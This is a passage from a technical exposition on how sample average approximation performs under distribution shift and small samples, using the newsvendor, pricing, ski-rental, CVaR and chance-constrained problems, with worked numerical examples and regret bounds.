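Take s = 9 and h = 1 again, with future demand uniform between 10 and 40. If past demand was one unit lower throughout, SAA with unlimited data stocks 36 instead of 37. The bound on regret is 10, but the actual regret is only 0.17, about 1% of the oracle's cost. When demand is spread out smoothly, as here, the regret from a small shift grows with the square of the shift.

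No method can have a worst-case regret much below the bound. Suppose that past demand was M with probability 1 − q and otherwise 0, so that every stock level from 0 to M had the same expected cost. The future probability of M could be higher by ε, which makes M the best stock, or lower by ε, which makes 0 the best stock. The past data are the same in both cases. Stocking x gives a regret of (s + h)(M − x)ε in the first case and (s + h)xε in the second, and at least one of these is (s + h)Mε/2 or more. This is half the upper bound for a Kolmogorov or total-variation shift of ε. Changing the probability by ε/M instead gives the same result for the Wasserstein distance. Besbes and colleagues conclude that SAA attains the best possible rate for the newsvendor under all three distances.

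A small ε does not guarantee a small regret if M is large. Suppose a shortage costs 199 per unit and a leftover 1, so q is 0.995. Demand has always been 10, but in the future it will be 10,000 in 1% of periods. The shift is only 0.01 in Kolmogorov or total-variation distance. SAA stocks 10, at an expected cost of 19,880 per period, while a stock of 10,000 would cost 9,890. The problem is again a rare event missing from the record, but here even an unlimited record would not contain it.

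With a limited sample, sampling error adds to the shift. If the n past observations all come from one shifted distribution, the gap between the empirical distribution function and the future one is at most ε + 1.36/√n with 95% confidence. At ε = 0.05, the sampling term falls below the shift term after about 740 observations. Beyond that point, a seller gains more from data closer to the future distribution than from more of the same data.

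### Pricing: a tiny shift can cost all the revenue

For a fixed price x, the revenue as a function of the customer's value has a single jump of size x, which is at most M. Pricing therefore passes the test for Kolmogorov and total-variation shifts, and SAA's regret is at most 2Mε.

Again, no method can improve on this order. Suppose half of past customers valued the product at 100 and the other half at 50. Prices of 100 and 50 would both have earned an average of 50 per customer. If the share of customers with the higher value can change by 2 percentage points in either direction, a price of 100 will earn either 52 or 48, while a price of 50 will still earn 50. The seller cannot tell from past data which way the share will move, and the wrong price loses 2 per customer, which is Mε.

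The test fails for the Wasserstein distance, because at a jump no limit on the slope holds. The failure is as bad as it could be. Suppose all past customers had a value of 100, and all future ones have a value of 99.99. SAA charges 100 and sells nothing, while a price of 99.99 would have sold to everyone. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, and making it smaller does not help. If values fall to 99.9999, SAA still loses everything. Besbes and colleagues show that SAA therefore has no useful guarantee for pricing under Wasserstein shifts, even with unlimited data and an arbitrarily small ε. (The cost in the ski-rental problem also jumps, which the next section covers.)

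This requires many customers with values at or just above the SAA price. If past values were uniform between 0 and 100, SAA with unlimited data charges 50. If every value then falls by 1, the price of 50 earns 24.5 per customer and the best price, 49.5, earns 24.5025, so the regret is negligible. But values can bunch in real markets. If another shop sells the same product for 100, few customers will pay more than 100 for it here. If that shop lowers its price by a cent, many values fall from 100 to 99.99 at once.

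### Why a small discount restores the guarantee

A price that is slightly too low loses a little on each sale, while one that is slightly too high can lose all the sales. The seller should therefore charge a bit less than the SAA price. Let δ be the size of the discount.

1. If values move by at most ε on average, at most a share ε/δ of customers can have values that moved by more than δ. The discounted price therefore sells to at least as large a share of future customers as the SAA price did of past ones, minus ε/δ.
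2. Compared with the revenue that the SAA price would have earned in the past, the seller loses at most δ per customer through the discount and at most M · ε/δ through lost sales.
3. The same argument in the other direction shows that the best future revenue exceeds the best past revenue by at most δ + Mε/δ.

Adding the two losses gives

regret ≤ 2δ + 2Mε/δ.

A larger discount increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest at δ = √(Mε), where it equals 4√(Mε).

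With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the discount is 1. The seller in the example charges 99 instead of 100, sells to everyone, and has a regret of 0.99 instead of 99.99. Because of the square root, a shift one hundredth the size reduces the regret bound only to a tenth.

The seller needs only a rough estimate of ε to set the discount. If the estimate is too high or too low by a factor of four, the discount is off by a factor of two, and the bound rises by only 25%, from 4√(Mε) to 5√(Mε).

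Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(Mε). The reason can be seen in the example where all past customers had a value of 100 and ε = 0.01. If the seller's discount is 1 or more and values do not change, the seller loses at least 1 per customer. If the discount is smaller, say 0.5, the values of almost 2% of customers can fall to just below 99.5, because this is an average move of 0.01 across all customers. The seller, who charges 99.5, then loses almost 2% of sales, or about 2 per customer, compared with a price just below 99.5, at which everyone would have bought. Whatever the discount, the regret in one of these two futures is at least about 1, the value of √(Mε) here. Choosing the discount at random changes only the constant.

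### One extreme customer can set the price

Even without a shift, SAA can perform very badly in pricing if a few customers value the product extremely highly. Pricing researchers usually call the method empirical revenue maximisation, as in *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?* (2018).

Suppose that for any price z of at least 1, a customer's value is at least z with probability 1/z^1.5. A price of z then earns an average of 1/√z per customer, so the best price is 1, which sells to everyone. In a sample of 100 customers, charging the lowest value earns about 100 in total. But if one of them has a value of 150, a single sale at that price would earn more, and SAA will typically choose it. Only about one future customer in 1,837 will pay 150, so the seller earns about 0.08 per customer instead of 1. About 5% of samples of 100 contain a value of 150 or more.

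Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2014), in *Revenue Maximization with a Single Sample*, point out that when values are heavy-tailed, the chance of such a mistake may not disappear as the sample grows. SAA therefore has no sample-size guarantee that covers every regular distribution. A distribution is regular if the expected revenue, plotted against the probability of a sale, forms a concave curve (one that never bends upwards). Examples include the uniform, the exponential and some power laws.

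The power law in the example is regular, and a similar one shows that the problem can persist in very large samples. If the exponent is 1.05 instead of 1.5, the best price is still 1. But in about 39% of samples of a million observations, the highest value exceeds a million, and SAA then charges that value or another one near the top. A price of a million earns only half of the optimal revenue. For any larger sample, an exponent even closer to 1 causes the same problem.

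### The guarded rule

Dhangwatnotai and colleagues propose a simple correction called the guarded empirical reserve (a reserve is the lowest price that a seller will accept). From here on, ε is the share of the optimal revenue that the seller is willing to lose, rather than a shift. The seller may use a past value as the price only if εn or more of the n observations are at least that high. The highest values still count as sales at lower prices. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* describes the guard as a form of regularisation, the general term for restrictions that stop a method from fitting chance patterns in its data.

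With 100 observations and ε = 0.05, the guarded rule cannot choose any of the four highest values as the price. In the example with the value of 150, the fifth highest value is typically about 7, and five sales at 7 earn far less than 100 sales at 1. The rule therefore sets a price of about 1 and earns almost the full revenue.

The guard costs the seller little revenue when the distribution is regular, even if the best price sells very rarely. Suppose the best price sells with probability below ε. The revenue curve is concave, so it lies on or above the straight line from its peak to its right-hand end, where every customer buys and revenue is at least zero. At a sale probability of ε, the line is still at least 1 − ε times as high as the peak. The seller can therefore ignore every price that sells with probability below ε and lose at most a share ε of the optimal revenue.

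The guard also determines how much data the seller needs. The rarest sales that the rule considers occur with probability ε, so about εn observations are available to estimate their frequency. Estimating a frequency to within a relative error of ε takes about 1/ε² such observations. Setting εn equal to 1/ε² gives n = 1/ε³. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues prove that, for every regular distribution, a sample of order

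(1/ε³) · (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/α))

is enough for the guarded rule to earn at least 1 − ε times the optimal revenue with probability at least 1 − α.

*Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2018) proves that, for regular distributions, no method can guarantee a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue with fewer than order 1/ε³ observations. The proof uses two regular distributions that differ only among the fraction 6ε of customers with the highest values. For ε = 0.01, revenue in the first distribution keeps rising with the price, and only prices above about 32 come within 3% of the optimum. In the second, the best price is about 16, and prices above about 30 lose more than 3%. No price comes within 3% of the optimum for both, so the seller must find out which distribution applies. Only about 6% of the observations help to distinguish the two distributions, which look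 very similar even among those observations. For this pair, any method that guarantees 99% of the optimal revenue needs somewhat over a thousand observations.

### Lighter tails require far less data

Many distributions satisfy a stricter condition, a monotone hazard rate. This means that if the price rises by a small fixed amount, the share of customers lost, among those who would have paid the starting price, never falls as the starting price goes up. Uniform and exponential distributions satisfy the condition, but power laws do not, because customers who would pay a very high price would often pay much more.

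Under this condition, plain SAA works without a guard, and Huang and colleagues prove that a sample of order (1/ε)^1.5 is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Estimating the revenue from a single price to within a share ε takes more observations, about 1/ε². Two facts make this possible.

First, the best price always sells with a probability of at least 1/e, or 37%, so the decision does not depend on rare customers. Second, revenue falls quickly on either side of the best price. If a price's sale probability differs from the best price's by d, that price loses at least d²/4 of the optimal revenue. A price that loses a share ε of the optimal revenue therefore has a sale probability within 2√ε of the best price's.

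When we compare this price with the best one on the sample, customers with values above both prices buy at either, so the chance variation in their number mostly cancels. The remaining error comes from the number of customers with values between the two prices. That number is at most about 2√ε · n, and it varies by chance by about the square root of √ε · n. SAA picks the worse price only if its comparison is off by about εn. This is unlikely once εn is well above the square root of √ε · n, which means once n is well above (1/ε)^1.5.

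The table gives the orders that Huang and colleagues found for four kinds of knowledge about customers' values. Their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. The last column ignores constants and these factors, so it is useful only for comparing rows.

| What the seller knows | Order of the sample size | For a loss of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone hazard rate | 1/ε^1.5 | 1,000 |
| Regular | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |
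| Values lie between 1 and H | H/ε² | 10,000 · H |
| The best price sells with a probability of at least u | 1/(uε²) | 10,000/u |

The third row follows from the fourth. A price of 1 sells to everyone and earns 1, so a price of up to H can only be best if it sells with a probability of at least 1/H. Hoeffding's inequality would give a larger sample size than the third row, of order H²/ε², because it uses only the range of the revenue. The sample size in the third row is smaller because the revenue from a price of H that sells with probability 1/H has a variance of only about H.

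Later work has relaxed the assumptions. For single-item auctions in which all bidders face the same reserve price, *Beyond Regularity* (2024) extends the results for monotone-hazard-rate and regular distributions to wider families without increasing the order of the sample size. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026) considers a seller who posts prices and learns only whether each customer buys. For regular distributions, one fully observed value and about 1/ε³ yes-or-no answers are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The seller uses the single value to find roughly what range of prices to try. The number of observations needed is of the same order as when the seller sees what every customer would pay.

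### Pricing from a single observation

If the seller has only one past value, SAA charges that value. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues show that for regular distributions this earns at least half of the optimal revenue on average. Charging a randomly drawn value is the same as choosing a sale probability uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the expected revenue is the area under the curve of revenue against sale probability. For regular distributions this curve is concave, so the region under it contains a triangle with a base of 1 and the same height as the curve's peak. That height is the optimal revenue, and the triangle's area is half of it.

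Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed rule based on one observation can guarantee more than half the optimal revenue for all regular distributions. If the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, however, charging 85% of the observed value guarantees at least 58.9%, and no fixed rule can guarantee more than about 68%. The discount helps for much the same reason as it does under a Wasserstein shift. If all values lie close together, half the time a new customer's value is below the observed value. A small discount then nearly doubles sales and hardly lowers the price.

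### Too much weight on a rare customer, or none at all

In the power-law example, SAA gives the customer with a value of 150 a weight of 1 in 100, about 18 times the true probability. If no such customer had appeared in the sample, the weight would have been zero. Overweighting a rare value can lead to large losses in pricing, while giving it no weight leads to large losses in the protection problem.

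The guard prevents the first error but can cause the second. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 has a value of 1,000,000 and the rest have a value of zero. The best price is 1,000,000, which earns 1,000 per customer. About 90% of samples of 100 contain only zeros, so the seller can only guess the price. Huang and colleagues use a family of such distributions to show that no sample size is enough without some assumption about values. Once a high-value customer appears in the sample, SAA charges the right price. The guarded rule with ε = 0.05 never does, even with unlimited data, because it ignores any price that fewer than 5% of customers would pay. The guarantee for the guarded rule does not apply here because this distribution is not regular.

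The seller may not be able to tell from a single sample which error to worry about. Suppose that 99 past customers had values close to 1 and one had a value of 150. If the values follow a power law like the one above, the seller should charge about 1. But if 1% of customers are businesses that would all pay 150, a price of 150 is better because it earns an average of 1.5 per customer. Huang and colleagues note that mixtures of common distributions, which can arise when customers fall into groups like these, need not be regular. The seller has to use other knowledge to decide whether the high value represents a group of customers or was a one-off.

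The two errors also differ in how quickly people notice them. A seller who charges 150 because of one highly unusual customer will see sales almost stop, and can lower the price within days, but going without protection seems like the right decision until the disaster happens.

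## Ski rental: why SAA may never buy

In the ski-rental problem, a simple rule can do far better than SAA when the distribution shifts by a small Kolmogorov distance, because the policy SAA produces may be never to buy the skis. In the newsvendor and pricing problems, no method does much better than SAA under such a shift.

As before, the skier rents at 1 per day for up to x days and then buys for b. The longest possible trip lasts M days, so x = M means never buying. If S(t) is the probability that a trip lasts longer than t days, the expected cost is

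G(x) = ∫ S(t) dt + b · S(x), with t running from 0 to x.

In the examples below, b = 10 and M = 1,000 unless stated otherwise. Buying at once never costs more than 10, so the oracle's expected cost cannot exceed 10. The expected cost of never buying is the average trip length, which a few long trips can dominate. If 1% of trips last 1,000 days, those trips alone add 10 to the average. So a skier who underestimates the frequency of such trips by one percentage point underestimates the cost of never buying by the full price of the skis.

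### Never buying can look best even with unlimited data

Besbes and colleagues prove that SAA's worst-case regret under a Kolmogorov shift of ε is at least Mε, no matter how much data the skier has. The argument is easiest to follow when trip lengths are exponentially distributed.

1. Suppose past trips lasted 10 days on average. With an exponential distribution, anyone still skiing can expect 10 more days, however long the trip has already lasted. Renting for those days costs 10, and so does buying, so all plans have the same expected cost.
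2. Now make past trips slightly shorter, with an average of 9.99 days. Renting is then a little cheaper than buying at every moment, and SAA with unlimited data never buys.
3. In the future, let the 1% of trips that used to be the shortest last 1,000 days instead. This is a shift of 0.01 in both Kolmogorov and total-variation distance. The average trip now lasts about 20 days, so never buying costs about 20, while buying at once still costs 10.

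The regret is about 10, or Mε. Always buying at once, whatever the data, would give a regret no larger than that on any distribution. If the longest trips lasted 10,000 days instead of 1,000, the regret would be about 100.

### A cap on the waiting time

The remedy comes from work by Diakonikolas and colleagues in 2021 on how many past trips a skier needs to see in order to choose well. The skier follows SAA but buys by day

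T = b · ln(1/ε)

at the latest, which is day 46 if ε = 0.01. This costs little even when a longer wait would be optimal, because a long wait can only be optimal if very few trips last that long.

To see why, let x* be the optimal duration. Let A(t) be the expected spending after day t under the optimal plan, where the expectation is over all trips, including those that have ended by day t.

1. The skier could buy on day t if the trip is still going on, which would cost b · S(t) on average. The optimal plan costs no more than this, so A(t) ≤ b · S(t).
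2. While the skier rents, A(t) falls by S(t) per day, because each trip still in progress uses up one day's rent. By step 1, S(t) is at least A(t)/b, so A(t) loses at least a fraction 1/b of its value per day.
3. At the start, A(0) is at most b, the cost of buying at once. It follows that A(t) ≤ b · e^(−t/b).

On the day of purchase, the remaining spending is b · S(x*). Therefore

S(x*) ≤ e^(−x*/b).

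With b = 10, renting for 46 days and then buying can be optimal only if at most 1% of trips last longer than 46 days.

The same argument limits how much the cap can add to the skier's cost. Suppose every plan that buys by day T costs at least δ more than the optimal plan. Then b · S(t) is at least A(t) + δ on every day up to T, so steps 2 and 3 apply to A(t) + δ. They show that A(T) + δ is at most b · e^(−T/b) = bε, so δ is at most bε. In the example, the cap adds at most 0.1 to the cost if the skier chooses the best plan it allows.

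The shift can still lead the skier to choose the wrong one of these plans. It changes S(t) by at most ε on any day. When the skier compares two plans, the rent up to the earlier purchase date is common to both and cancels. What remains is at most T days of rent and two possible purchases, so the shift changes the cost difference by at most (T + 2b)ε. Adding the cost of the cap gives

regret ≤ (T + 3b)ε = bε · (ln(1/ε) + 3).

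For b = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.76, compared with about 10 for SAA. It does not depend on M, the longest possible trip. Without the cap, the same comparison gives a bound of (M + 2b)ε, or 10.2, so the exponential example is close to the worst case for SAA.

The skier has to estimate ε to set the cap, but a rough estimate is enough. If the true shift is 0.01 and the skier assumes 0.0001, the cap moves from day 46 to day 92 and the bound rises from 0.76 to 1.12. If the skier assumes 0.1, the cap moves to day 23 and the bound rises to 1.43.

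No rule can reduce the worst-case regret below the order of bε. Suppose all past trips lasted 10 days, so buying at once and renting throughout both cost 10. If 1% of future trips last 5 days, buying at once costs 0.05 more than renting. If 1% last 1,000 days instead, renting for 10 days and then buying costs 0.1 more than buying at once. The past data are the same in both cases, so any rule has a regret of at least about 0.03 in one of them. The capped rule's worst-case regret is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

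### How the cap performs with a limited sample

The derivation uses only the distance between the distribution the skier optimises against and the future one, so it also covers sampling error if we treat the past record as the shifted distribution. With n i.i.d. past trips, the DKW inequality bounds this distance by 1.36/√n with 95% confidence. Setting ε to this value gives the following guarantees for b = 10.

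| Past trips | Distance | Latest purchase | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | day 16 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.136 | day 20 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | day 31 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | day 43 | 1.0 |

With about 40 or more trips, the bound is better than the 10 that buying at once guarantees. If the future also differs from the past, the shift adds to the distance. These figures are worst cases, and typical regret is much lower.

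Without a cap, SAA can do badly on small samples, because past trips don't show when to buy once a trip has outlasted all of them. Every rental duration from the length of the longest past trip up to M has the same average cost on the sample. Suppose that 99% of trips last one day and 1% last 1,000 days. About 37% of samples of 100 trips contain no long trip, and every rental duration from 1 to 1,000 days then has an average cost of 1 on the sample. A skier who breaks the tie by never buying will pay 10.99 per trip on average, whereas buying after the first day would cost 1.10, the lowest possible average. With the cap, the worst tied plan is to buy after 20 days, which costs 1.29.

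If the skier always chooses the shortest of the tied durations, SAA has a cap built in. The chosen duration x̂, unless it is zero, is then the length of some past trip, so at least one of the n trips was still in progress until that day. In the last b days before the purchase, the rent comes to at least b/n per trip on average. The bound on A(t), applied to the sample, says that spending from that point on is at most b · e^(−(x̂−b)/b). Combining the two gives

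x̂ ≤ b · (1 + ln n).

With 100 past trips, this skier buys after 56 days at the latest. If trips can last 1,000 days, SAA would rank never buying strictly first only if the record contained about 10⁴³ trips. The lower bound of Besbes and colleagues applies in the limit of unlimited data, so at realistic sample sizes the danger is mostly in how the skier breaks ties. When never buying ties for best on the past trips, it is a tempting default because it requires no action.

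A skier whose trip has outlasted every past trip has been warned and still has time to buy, whereas the planner in the protection problem gets no sign of the event until the loss occurs.

### When trips become slightly longer

Under Wasserstein shifts the danger is reversed, and a skier who plans to buy on a particular day can lose much more than one who never buys. If trip lengths move by ε days on average, the average trip gets at most ε days longer, so never buying costs at most ε more.

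Suppose 90% of past trips lasted 5 days and 10% lasted 1,000. Under SAA, the skier rents for 5 days and then buys, at an average cost of 6. If the shorter trips then last 5.01 days, the skier buys skis on every trip, usually just before it ends, and pays 15. Renting for 5.01 days before buying would have cost 6.01 on average, so the regret is 8.99, although the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.009. The regret stays near 9 even if the increase in trip length is much smaller.

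Besbes and colleagues' remedy is to wait a little longer than SAA recommends, which works like the discount in the pricing problem. With a delay of δ days, only trips that lengthen by more than δ can lead to an unnecessary purchase. These are at most a share ε/δ of all trips, so they add at most bε/δ to the average cost. The delay itself adds at most δ in rent, and the longer trips add at most ε. As with the discount, the total counts twice, because the best past cost can exceed the best future cost by the same amount, so

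regret ≤ 2 · (δ + bε/δ + ε).

The best delay is δ = √(bε), which gives a bound of 4√(bε) + 2ε. For b = 10 and ε = 0.01, the delay is about a third of a day and the bound is about 1.3. In the example with the 5-day trips, waiting this much longer reduces the regret from 8.99 to 0.03.

A skier who pays by the whole day is less exposed to small shifts in trip length, because trips cannot all become slightly longer. An average change of 0.01 days then means that at most 1% of trips have changed. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) shows that when trips are measured in whole days, a Wasserstein shift of ε raises the expected cost of any fixed plan by at most bε. SAA with unlimited data therefore has regret of at most 2bε.

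### When the size of the error is unknown

Both the cap and the delay depend on ε, which the skier may not know. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) gives a rule that doesn't require ε. The skier has a forecast that assigns a probability to each possible trip length, in whole days. The empirical distribution of past trips is one such forecast, and SAA treats it as the true distribution.

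The rule combines a delay with a cap:

1. Find the best duration under the forecast, as SAA does.
2. Find the first day U after which at most a share 1/√b of trips continue, according to the forecast.
3. Take the shorter of the two durations, rent for a further √b days, and then buy.

The delay would be best if the error were exactly one day. Putting δ = √b into the bound above gives 2√b · (1 + ε) + 2ε, so without the cap the regret is of order √b for errors of up to a day and then grows in proportion to the error. The cap limits the regret to order b · log b, and Cui and Dinitz prove that it does not worsen the order of the guarantee for small errors.

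Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 per day to rent, and the forecast is an exponential distribution with an average of 50 days. Anyone still skiing can expect only 50 more days, which cost less to rent than skis cost to buy, so SAA never buys. Under the forecast, fewer than 10% of trips last longer than 116 days, so the rule buys after 126. If the forecast is right, SAA costs an average of 50 per trip and the rule costs about 4 more. If trips actually last 10,000 days, the rule costs 226 per trip and SAA costs 10,000.

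Knowing the error ε would help, because Besbes and colleagues then achieve a regret of order √(bε) + ε. With b = 100 and an error of 4 days, this is about 24, compared with about 40 for the rule of Cui and Dinitz, ignoring constants. For very small errors, plain SAA has a better guarantee than the delayed rule. Its bound of 2bε is below 20 when ε is below 0.1, while the delayed rule's bound is at least 20 even if the forecast is perfect.

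Cui and Dinitz also prove several limits on what any rule can do, even one that chooses the purchase date at random.

Purohit and colleagues showed in 2018 that a skier given a single predicted number of days can keep the extra cost to at most the number of days by which the prediction is wrong. Cui and Dinitz prove that when the prediction is a distribution, no strategy can guarantee regret proportional to the error, even with an additional term that grows like b raised to a power below 1.

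A second result shows that a bound that is a multiple of ε, with nothing added, needs a multiple of order b. To see why, suppose skis cost 100 and 1% of past trips lasted one day, 0.5% lasted two days and all others lasted for years. Buying at once costs 100, and renting for one day and then buying costs the same on average. If the two-day trips shorten to one day, renting first becomes cheaper by 0.5. If half of the one-day trips lengthen to two days, it becomes more expensive by 0.5. In both cases the average change is only 0.005 days, and the skier cannot tell from the record which to expect.

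For bounds that treat all errors below one day alike, as theirs does, the factor √b is also the best possible.

Any rule with regret of order √b under a correct forecast must have regret of order b · log b under some wrong one. In the example with b = 100 and an average of 50 days, renting for x days and then buying costs 50 · e^(−x/50) more than never buying. To keep this excess below √b = 10, the skier must wait at least 80 days before buying. If the trip goes on for years, all that rent is wasted. In general the wait is (b/2) · ln(√b/2) days, which grows faster than the price of the skis. At b = 10,000 it is about 19,600 days, and the rent comes to nearly twice the purchase price. Buying at once would limit the regret to b, but it would cost twice the optimum whenever such a forecast was correct.

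### Guarantees that hold for every trip

A skier who distrusts the data entirely can use the break-even rule, which Karlin and colleagues analysed in the 1980s: rent for b − 1 days and then buy. In the worst case, the trip ends on the day of purchase, and the skier pays 2b − 1 when the lowest possible cost was b. The skier therefore pays less than twice the lowest possible cost on every trip, whatever the distribution of trip lengths. Choosing the purchase day at random, with suitable probabilities, reduces the worst-case ratio of expected cost to lowest possible cost to about 1.58.

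SAA has no such protection. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) shows that even one piece of wrong advice can be very expensive. A skier who follows advice to keep renting on a trip of D days pays D/b times the optimum when D is greater than b. On a 1,000-day trip with b = 10, the skier pays 100 times the optimum.

Cui and Dinitz offer a compromise rule with a parameter θ between 0 and 1, set higher when the forecast is trusted less. The rule's expected cost is at most (1 + θ) times the sum of the oracle's cost and the regret bound of their main rule. It is also at most (1 + 1/θ) times the oracle's cost, however wrong the forecast. At θ = 1 the second bound is twice the oracle's cost, the same as for the break-even rule. At θ = 0.5 the two factors are 1.5 and 3.

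Kim and Fan use a similar setting in a simpler way. Their "clamp" takes the best purchase day under the forecast and moves it, if necessary, into the range from θb to b/θ. The cost then never exceeds

1 + 1/θ − 1/b

times the cost with perfect foresight. For b = 100 and θ = 0.5, the skier buys between day 50 and day 200 and never pays more than 2.99 times the minimum. The upper end of the range does the same job as the cap b · ln(1/ε), and the lower end protects against buying skis for a trip that turns out to be short.

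This protection can add cost even when the forecast is perfect. If all trips last 1,000 days, buying at once costs 100, but the clamped skier rents for 49 days first and pays 149. Kim and Fan say their policy approaches the optimum as forecasts become accurate, but this is true only if the best purchase day is inside the range or buying at the nearest end of the range costs no more.

Within the range, the full distribution is more useful than a single predicted number. In an example from Kim and Fan, half of all trips last two thirds of b and the other half last twice b, which is 60 and 180 days if skis cost 90. Renting for 60 days and then buying costs 105 on average. With θ = 1/3, an earlier method by Purohit and colleagues, which uses a single predicted length, buys on about day 30 or day 270 and costs about 120 either way. In experiments with uniform, bell-shaped, geometric and two-peaked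 forecasts, Kim and Fan's methods performed roughly 5% to 20% better under correct forecasts than adapted versions of the earlier methods, with the same worst-case guarantees. The gains were largest for the geometric and two-peaked forecasts.

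## Optimising for the tail itself: CVaR and probability constraints

Most planners don't need a guarantee that holds on every ski trip. A planner who fears rare disasters can instead minimise the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or limit the probability of failure. Both approaches give rare outcomes more influence on the decision, but SAA still relies on the sample for information about those outcomes.

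### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 99% level is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases. Write τ (tau) for this tail share, here 0.01. In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is the result of a minimisation over an extra number t:

CVaR = minimum over t of { t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / τ }.

Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(loss > t)/τ. Raising t therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a share τ of losses exceed t. The best t, called the value-at-risk, is the cutoff exceeded by exactly a share τ of losses. The second term is then the average amount by which these worst losses exceed the cutoff, so the sum is their average.

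As Deo and Murthy (2023) explain in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, this formula is useful because it lets the planner minimise over the decision and t together, as an ordinary expected-cost problem. If the cost is convex in the decision, this problem is convex too.

On a sample, the formula gives the average of the worst τn losses. At the 99% level with 500 observations, τn is 5, so the result depends only on the five worst losses. If a decision's five worst losses were 40, 44, 50, 61 and 105, its sample CVaR would be 60. If the largest loss were 1,050 instead of 105, the sample CVaR would be 249. With 450 observations, τn is 4.5, and the fifth-worst loss gets half the weight of each of the other four.

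With so few relevant observations, the estimate is imprecise. For exponential losses with a mean of 1, the true CVaR at the 99% level is 5.6. With 500 observations, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.63, compared with 0.045 for the estimated mean. Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the mean would take about 199 times as many observations. Deo and Murthy say the sample size SAA needs grows in proportion to 1/τ. In an example they cite from Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, with 100 stocks and a tail share of 1 in 40, an investor needs about 14 years of data to get within 10% of the lowest possible CVaR.

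In the protection problem, with c = 5, L = 10,000 and p = 0.001, CVaR makes protection look far more valuable than expected cost does. One in ten of the worst 1% of periods contains the disaster, so going unprotected has a CVaR of 1,000, while protection has a CVaR of 5. One sighting of the disaster is enough for SAA to choose protection in samples of up to almost 200,000 observations, compared with 1,999 under expected cost. With 2,001 observations, the chance that SAA declines protection is 14% under CVaR, down from 41% under expected cost.

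With 500 observations, however, that chance is still 61%, because if the sample contains no disaster, even the worst unprotected period costs zero.

### Limits on the probability of failure

Some requirements limit how often a system may fail. For example, a grid operator may want the cheapest generating capacity that meets demand in at least 99% of periods. Such a requirement is called a probability constraint, or chance constraint. The permitted failure rate, r, is 1% in this example.

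A probability constraint ignores the size of a failure, so a shortage of one megawatt counts as much as a blackout. Limiting CVaR is stricter, because if the average of the worst 1% of losses is at most some level, no more than 1% of losses can exceed that level.

SAA replaces the probability of failure with the share of observations in which the decision would have failed. Suppose the operator has 100 past demands and allows one failure among them. The cheapest acceptable capacity is the second-largest demand. This capacity breaks the true 1% limit whenever at most one of the 100 demands was above the true 99% quantile, which happens in 74% of samples. With 1,000 demands and ten permitted failures, the cheapest capacity still breaks the limit in 58% of samples. Minimising cost selects the smallest capacity that meets the limit in the sample, so even a small sampling error can make it break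 the true limit.

Allowing no failures in the sample helps but is not always enough. The operator then builds for the largest past demand, but with 100 past demands still breaks the limit in 37% of samples. Reducing this to 5% takes 299 past demands, in line with the rule of three.

### The scenario approach

Requiring a decision to succeed in every sampled outcome is known as the scenario approach. With several quantities to choose, the planner can fit the decision more closely to the sample, so the same number of observations provides less assurance. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, calculated how much less. For any convex problem with d decision variables, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds r is at most

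P(fewer than d events in n trials, each with probability r).

With one variable this is (1 − r)ⁿ, as in the capacity example. The proof uses the fact that at most d observations determine the decision; removing any other observation would leave it unchanged. In the hardest problems exactly d observations always determine it, and the argument runs as follows.

1. The observations are interchangeable, so every group of d observations is equally likely to be the one that determines the decision.
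2. Let v be the true failure rate of the decision based on one such group. That group determines the decision for the whole sample if the decision also succeeds in the other n − d observations, which has probability (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.
3. The average of (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵈ must therefore equal one divided by the number of possible groups, for every n. Only one distribution of v satisfies all these equations, the one with P(v ≤ a) = aᵈ.
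4. Combining this distribution with steps 1 and 2 gives the probability above, which is exact for these problems and an upper bound for all other convex ones.

The table shows the resulting sample sizes. The last column is from Campi and Garatti.

| Permitted failure rate | 1 variable, 95% confidence | 10 variables, 95% confidence | 10 variables, 99.999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 311 | 581 |
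| 1% | 299 | 1,568 | 2,942 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,700 | 29,513 |

Guaranteeing a lower failure rate r takes many more observations than raising confidence to a very high level, because the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/r. With 500 observations and ten variables, the lowest failure rate a planner can guarantee with 95% confidence is about 3.1%.

Campi and Garatti give a geometric example. They draw 1,650 points at random from an arbitrary density in the plane and find the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip, and with a confidence of about 99.999% it contains at least 99% of the probability. The same guarantee holds for the smallest disc that contains the points, but it is conservative there because two points on opposite sides are sometimes enough to determine the disc.

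*On Feasibility of Sample Average Approximation Solutions* (Liu, 2020) shows that the same issue can arise without an explicit probability constraint. If a reservoir is too small for a severe drought, no later action may be able to supply enough water, and the model then assigns an infinite cost. A reservoir large enough for every sampled drought may still be too small for others. Liu proves a bound of the same form as Campi and Garatti's for a broad class of such problems, but it uses the number of separate limits that the decision must satisfy instead of the number of decision variables. It can therefore be useful when there are many variables and few limits.

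### Allowing some failures in the sample

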